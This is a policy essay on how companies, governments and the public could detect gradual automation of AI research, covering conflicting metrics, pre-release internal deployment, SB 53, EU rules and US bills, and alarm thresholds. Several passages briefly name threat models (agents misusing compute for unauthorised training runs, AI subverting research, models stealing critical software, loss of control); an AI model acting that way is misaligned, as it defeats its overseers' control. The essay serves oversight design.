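In cybersecurity, one warning sign can appear well before another. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking time horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models exceeded both trends. Public discoveries of vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply by August. But in October, Stewart (2026) highlighted Epoch AI data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. Anyone waiting for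 incidents to rise would have missed the two earlier signals, although acting on the first might have meant expecting harm that had not arrived by October.

### When three metrics disagree

A hypothetical company checks three metrics after six months. The 50% time horizon of its best model has risen from 10 hours to 40. Its researchers report a median speed-up of a factor of 2, the same as before. The number of researchers has grown by 20%. The first metric suggests rapid automation, the second suggests no change, and the third suggests that the company needs more people.

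Better test results, flat researcher estimates of how much AI helps, and a growing staff would all fit a company where AI had taken over much of the research. In that case, agents could handle longer tasks, researchers would have got used to the help and stopped counting the tasks they no longer do, and the company would be hiring because each person could direct so many agents. But the same figures would also appear if the company had trained its model on tasks like those in the test, the tools had become no more useful at work, and investors had funded recruitment.

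A rough calculation shows how little the managers can conclude from the three metrics. Suppose they start with a 20% estimate of the chance that AI has doubled the pace of their research. They then judge how many times likelier each observation would be if the pace had doubled than if it had not. A ratio of 1 means the observation gives them no reason to change their estimate. The ratios here are invented.

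| Observation | How many times likelier if AI has doubled the pace |
|---|---:|
| Time horizon has quadrupled | 1.3 |
| Staff report the same speed-up | 0.7 |
| Number of researchers is up 20% | 0.9 |
| Researchers spend half as much time doing the work themselves | 3 |
| People adopt most of AI's major recommendations unchanged | 4 |
| Software efficiency improves twice as fast as in a fixed base year | 5 |

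Multiplying the first three figures gives about 0.8, which lowers the managers' estimate only from 20% to 17%, so they have learned almost nothing from six months of measurement. If they then checked for the other three signs and observed them all, the estimate would rise to about 92%.

The multiplication assumes that the observations are independent, so 92% is too high if they share a cause. A reorganisation, for instance, could change both how researchers spend their time and how they record decisions. The second set would still be much more convincing because it tracks the effect from who does the work, to who steers it, to how fast the results arrive. Time records, approval forms and benchmark data also have different weaknesses, so one mistake is unlikely to distort all three.

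Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. Together, these two trends are the most telling sign that people may be losing control of the research, and both can occur even if research doesn't speed up.

The managers can act before every signal appears. Changes in how researchers spend their time would be reason enough to audit more of the agents' work, and they could appear months before a change in efficiency large enough to trust.

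## What governments and the public would learn, and when

The earliest signs of gradual automation are in a company's own records, such as those of how its researchers spend their time and which AI recommendations they accept. Outsiders mostly see only finished models, and see them late, because companies use new models for their own research before releasing them.

### Models at work before release

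A new model usually goes to a small team of testers first, then to most of the company's staff, then perhaps to a few partners, and finally to the public. Using a model inside the company is called internal deployment. A model that writes good research code can speed up work on its successor as soon as staff have it. The successor may already be in training by the time outsiders test the first model on public benchmarks.

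Companies seldom publish the dates, but a few cases give some idea of the delay.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it in December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI restricted its use on August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | At least 27 days |
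| Anthropic's Model 2 | Covered in a risk assessment as of July 15, 2026 | Still unreleased in mid-August | At least 1 month |

All the figures except the first are minimums, because staff probably had the models before the dates shown. The o3 that OpenAI released differed from the one it had announced, so part of o3's delay went into further development. A delay of one to seven months is a reasonable guess from so few cases.

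In 2025, most of the researchers Transformer interviewed thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Investors value a company partly by its technical lead, so hiding its best model is expensive. Davidson thought this might change once internal systems did most of the research, because keeping a model private could then be worth more than selling it. "One release ahead" is a vague measure because the time between releases varies. Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks this autumn, whereas companies used to go many months between major models.

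The same delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress is faster. Scores on Anthropic's internal index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rise by 29. A four-month delay would once have left outsiders 5 points behind and would now leave them almost 10 behind.

If the delay before outsiders see a company's progress stays constant, they still see an acceleration, only later, but if the delay grows, the acceleration looks smaller than it is. Suppose a company works at twice its old pace and, over one year, lengthens the delay from three months to six. Outsiders then see only nine months of the company's work in that year. That work equals 18 months of progress at the old pace, so the pace appears to have risen by half when it has doubled.

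Detecting an acceleration may take longer than waiting for a model's release. Anthropic's models began improving faster after October 2025, but METR published its estimate of the acceleration only in November 2026. Much of that year probably passed before there were enough new models to distinguish a trend from noise, and METR then needed eleven weeks with the company's data. Earlier access would have let outsiders start measuring sooner, but they would still have had to wait for enough models.

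### What current law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the risks of using models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

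A gradual speed-up in AI research does not by itself trigger any reporting requirement under SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. Faster research could lead to such an incident sooner, but it is not itself such an incident. Companies must also report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, but gradual acceleration doesn't qualify as one.

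SB 53 could still help indirectly, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks a commitment in its own framework. But under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met only when Anthropic determines that it is. The attorney general could hardly penalise the company for not making that determination when the evidence was nearly balanced.

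The quarterly summaries are more promising, because the company has to send them whether or not it has crossed a threshold. However, SB 53 does not specify what the assessments they summarize must measure, so a company could send a summary every quarter without mentioning the pace of its research. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Asking companies to include a measure of research pace in the summaries would be a modest change with a large benefit.

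New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The shorter deadline helps with sudden events, but gradual acceleration involves no incident that would start the 72-hour period.

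The European Union comes closer to covering automated research. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary July 2025 Code of Practice, which lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. Signatories divide such risks into tiers, estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must update a report if their case for the model's safety materially changes, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

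Under the code, a company would have to report after a gradual speed-up only if it judged that the speed-up had changed the risk from a model on the EU market. A model that the company keeps for its own research may fall outside these duties. The code calls for companies to assess models during development, but most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble makes an exception for models used only in internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

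### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, covers partial automation most clearly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, could make companies set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, but a limit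 on growth would apply no matter how much of the research people still did.

CAISI would have to choose the limit and measure whether a company had exceeded it, so it would face the same difficulties Anthropic had with its factor of two. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it this month, they would begin in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. At twice the old pace, those 18 months would bring three years' worth of progress. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but when change is gradual, an official seldom has a reason to do so on any particular day.

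The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a July version with independent audits, incident reporting and uniform national standards that would have avoided a patchwork of state rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's revised version sets a federal floor and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

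Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover partial automation depends on what the new category of recursive self-improvement means in practice. If it means AI that trains a better successor by itself, a company could report for years that this had not happened. If companies also had to assess how close they were to that point, they would have to examine the partial steps toward it.

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. This would strongly limit what the public can use but only weakly limit the acceleration of AI research, because a company could use the model for its own research for months before applying. If the regulator then refused approval, the company could keep using the model internally, where it speeds up research the most.

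| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a company report a gradual speed-up? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Only if its own risk assessment covers the speed-up |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not by itself |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary | Only if it judges that the speed-up changes the risk from a marketed model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably, if CAISI set a limit on growth |
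| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Depends on how regulators define recursive self-improvement |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Probably not before it seeks to release a model |

Without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk and asked an official to set up incident reporting at its first meeting in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. In November, California proposed independent monitors for AI companies. Auditors and monitors could notice gradual changes that incident reports would miss, if someone asks them to examine the pace of research.

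### What governments would need to see

Britain has experts who could interpret the evidence but no power to demand it. AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It relies on their goodwill, and its pre-release access has been under threat. AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements and wants to help the industry develop technical standards.

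AISI's November primer covers the evidence that would help governments and the public track automated AI research. AISI argues that as AI does more of the research, each generation of AI shapes the next more, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. On this reasoning, governments need to know AI's share of the work as well as the pace of progress. If they tracked only pace, they would miss a company where progress had not sped up but AI did most of the research and could pass its flaws on to later models. AISI also worries that new abilities will outpace safeguards, which implies that governments need to know how long it takes to test a model and fix the problems found.

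Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for urgent international agreement on recursive self-improvement, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, December 1, 2026).

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) make a detailed case for tying safety measures to automated research. They held a two-day workshop with 20 people from universities, industry, civil society and government, who broadly agreed on four measures that companies should have in place before AI reaches certain levels.

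A company should have two of the measures in place by the time AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. It should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do that work. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. Clymer and colleagues consider this level of automation reached when giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

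That definition is useful because it covers partial automation and doesn't depend on measuring the pace of progress. By that definition, at least one company has probably reached the level already. Kwa estimated a labour uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when people still led most of its research. If output is proportional to labour, a company with that uplift would keep 40% of its output without AI, but 50% if it laid off half its staff and kept AI.

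The other two measures are due by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities rapidly (within a year, for example), with little compute and the help of only a handful of people. Companies should then quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers, their own staff and the models themselves from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never reach this level.

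Clymer and colleagues call their non-binding levels "communication tools, not triggers for action". They still want companies to start preparing now, because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They think automation is unlikely to surprise the companies themselves, which can watch their own productivity figures. Governments are in a worse position because, at the time of writing, the American and British institutes tested models only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing internal models continuously, interviewing or surveying technical staff, and giving governments new powers to intervene quickly.

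The main gap in their proposal is that companies would have to inform governments only at the later level, so a company could automate most of its research without having to tell any government. Chan and colleagues would start earlier, and recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their compute, and compute's share of research spending. The reports could be industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's figures.

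However, industry-wide figures can hide the change that matters most. If the pace doubles at one of three companies and stays the same at the others, the average rises by only a third. With so few companies, publishing totals also does little to protect secrets, because each company can subtract its own figure to get the combined figure for the other two. A government could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the average. It would then see the acceleration, though the public might not.

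### Secrecy and subpoenas

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help its rivals do the same, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting so much of METR's evidence. Details of where a company runs its best unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal those models. But secrecy can also help a company that wants to avoid new duties or public criticism.

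The public can learn a lot without these details. People outside the company mainly need to know how much faster its research has become, how much of that research people still check, and whether its experts think it may have crossed a threshold. A rival can't learn how to achieve the same speed from a figure such as 1.9. The figure might encourage the rival to invest more in automation, but OpenAI and Anthropic already encourage this by advertising how much of their research AI does.

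Confidential reporting would protect sensitive details while letting a government act. But it would leave voters unable to judge whether the government had acted well. A reasonable compromise is to give officials the full evidence and the public the main estimates, with their ranges and an explanation of what is missing.

Congress could get some of the data without passing a new law if a committee subpoenaed the unredacted version of METR's report or the company records behind it. Trade secrecy is generally not a valid reason to refuse. A subpoena would suit the dispute over Anthropic's threshold because the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. Committee staff could examine it in private with independent experts.

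A subpoena would be less useful for following gradual change. It produces records that a company already has, so lawmakers would learn little from a company that had never measured the pace of change. They would also have to keep issuing new subpoenas to stay up to date, and a company could delay each one by fighting it in court. Members of Congress might also publish sensitive material.

Subpoenas could also discourage voluntary cooperation. Anthropic chose to let METR examine its data, and METR wrote a full report with more detail than either organization published. If Congress subpoenaed that report, other companies might refuse similar reviews or keep fewer records. A law requiring every frontier company to keep the same records would remove this disincentive.

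### A trigger, graded steps or regular reports

Lawmakers have to decide who gets to see the information and what a company must do with it. They could require a major response once a company crosses a single threshold, like OpenAI's Critical level. They could add duties in steps as progress speeds up. Or they could require regular reports with no threshold, much as SB 53 does for assessments of internal use.

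Suppose a regulator measures a company's pace every quarter, and the readings are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The next table shows how often different thresholds would produce a false alarm if the pace never changed, and the median time to a real alarm if the pace rose steadily to three times its old level over three years.

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm in three years | Wait for a real alarm | True pace by then |
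|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times the old pace | 87% | 9 months | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 41% | 15 months | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 4% | 27 months | 2.3 times |

With a single trigger, the regulator has to choose one row. A threshold of 1.5 gives an early warning, but a false alarm is too likely to justify halting development. A threshold of 3 makes a halt easier to justify, but in this example the company would speed up for more than two years without any new duty.

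With graded steps, the regulator could use all three rows. It could send in outside evaluators when the pace reaches 1.5 times the old one, require better security and more checking of agents' work at 2 times, and halt development at 3 times. False alarms would be frequent, but most would lead only to an outside review. Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies do something similar by strengthening their control and security measures as automation increases.

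Graded steps also have drawbacks. Each added threshold gives people another one to argue about, and officials may stop taking the lowest step seriously after several false alarms. The regulator would need a rule for removing duties if later readings showed that progress had slowed, or the duties imposed after every false alarm would be permanent.

Regular reporting cannot produce a false alarm, because no figure triggers a response. Companies would also have less reason to dispute the figures or avoid collecting them. But nobody would have to act on the reports, and readers could get used to each small change.

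The quarterly readings would also still be noisy. In the example where the pace triples over three years, someone fitting a trend line to them would typically need about two and a half years of reports to rule out a steady pace at the 95% level. The reports would therefore need to include measures that change earlier, such as how researchers spend their time, and compare them with a fixed starting year.

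The reporting schedule matters more as progress speeds up. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes a possible acceleration that would compress years of progress into months. An annual report could then arrive after most of the change had happened. Companies could report every quarter and also whenever they gave most of their staff a new model, so that faster development led to more frequent reports.

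Regular reports and graded steps would work better together. The reports would provide a baseline before anyone had a reason to dispute it, and the steps would oblige someone to respond to what the reports showed. The company should not decide when it has reached a step, because it would have the same reasons for delay that Anthropic had in 2026. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company could gather the evidence and CAISI could decide, though probably not before mid-2028.
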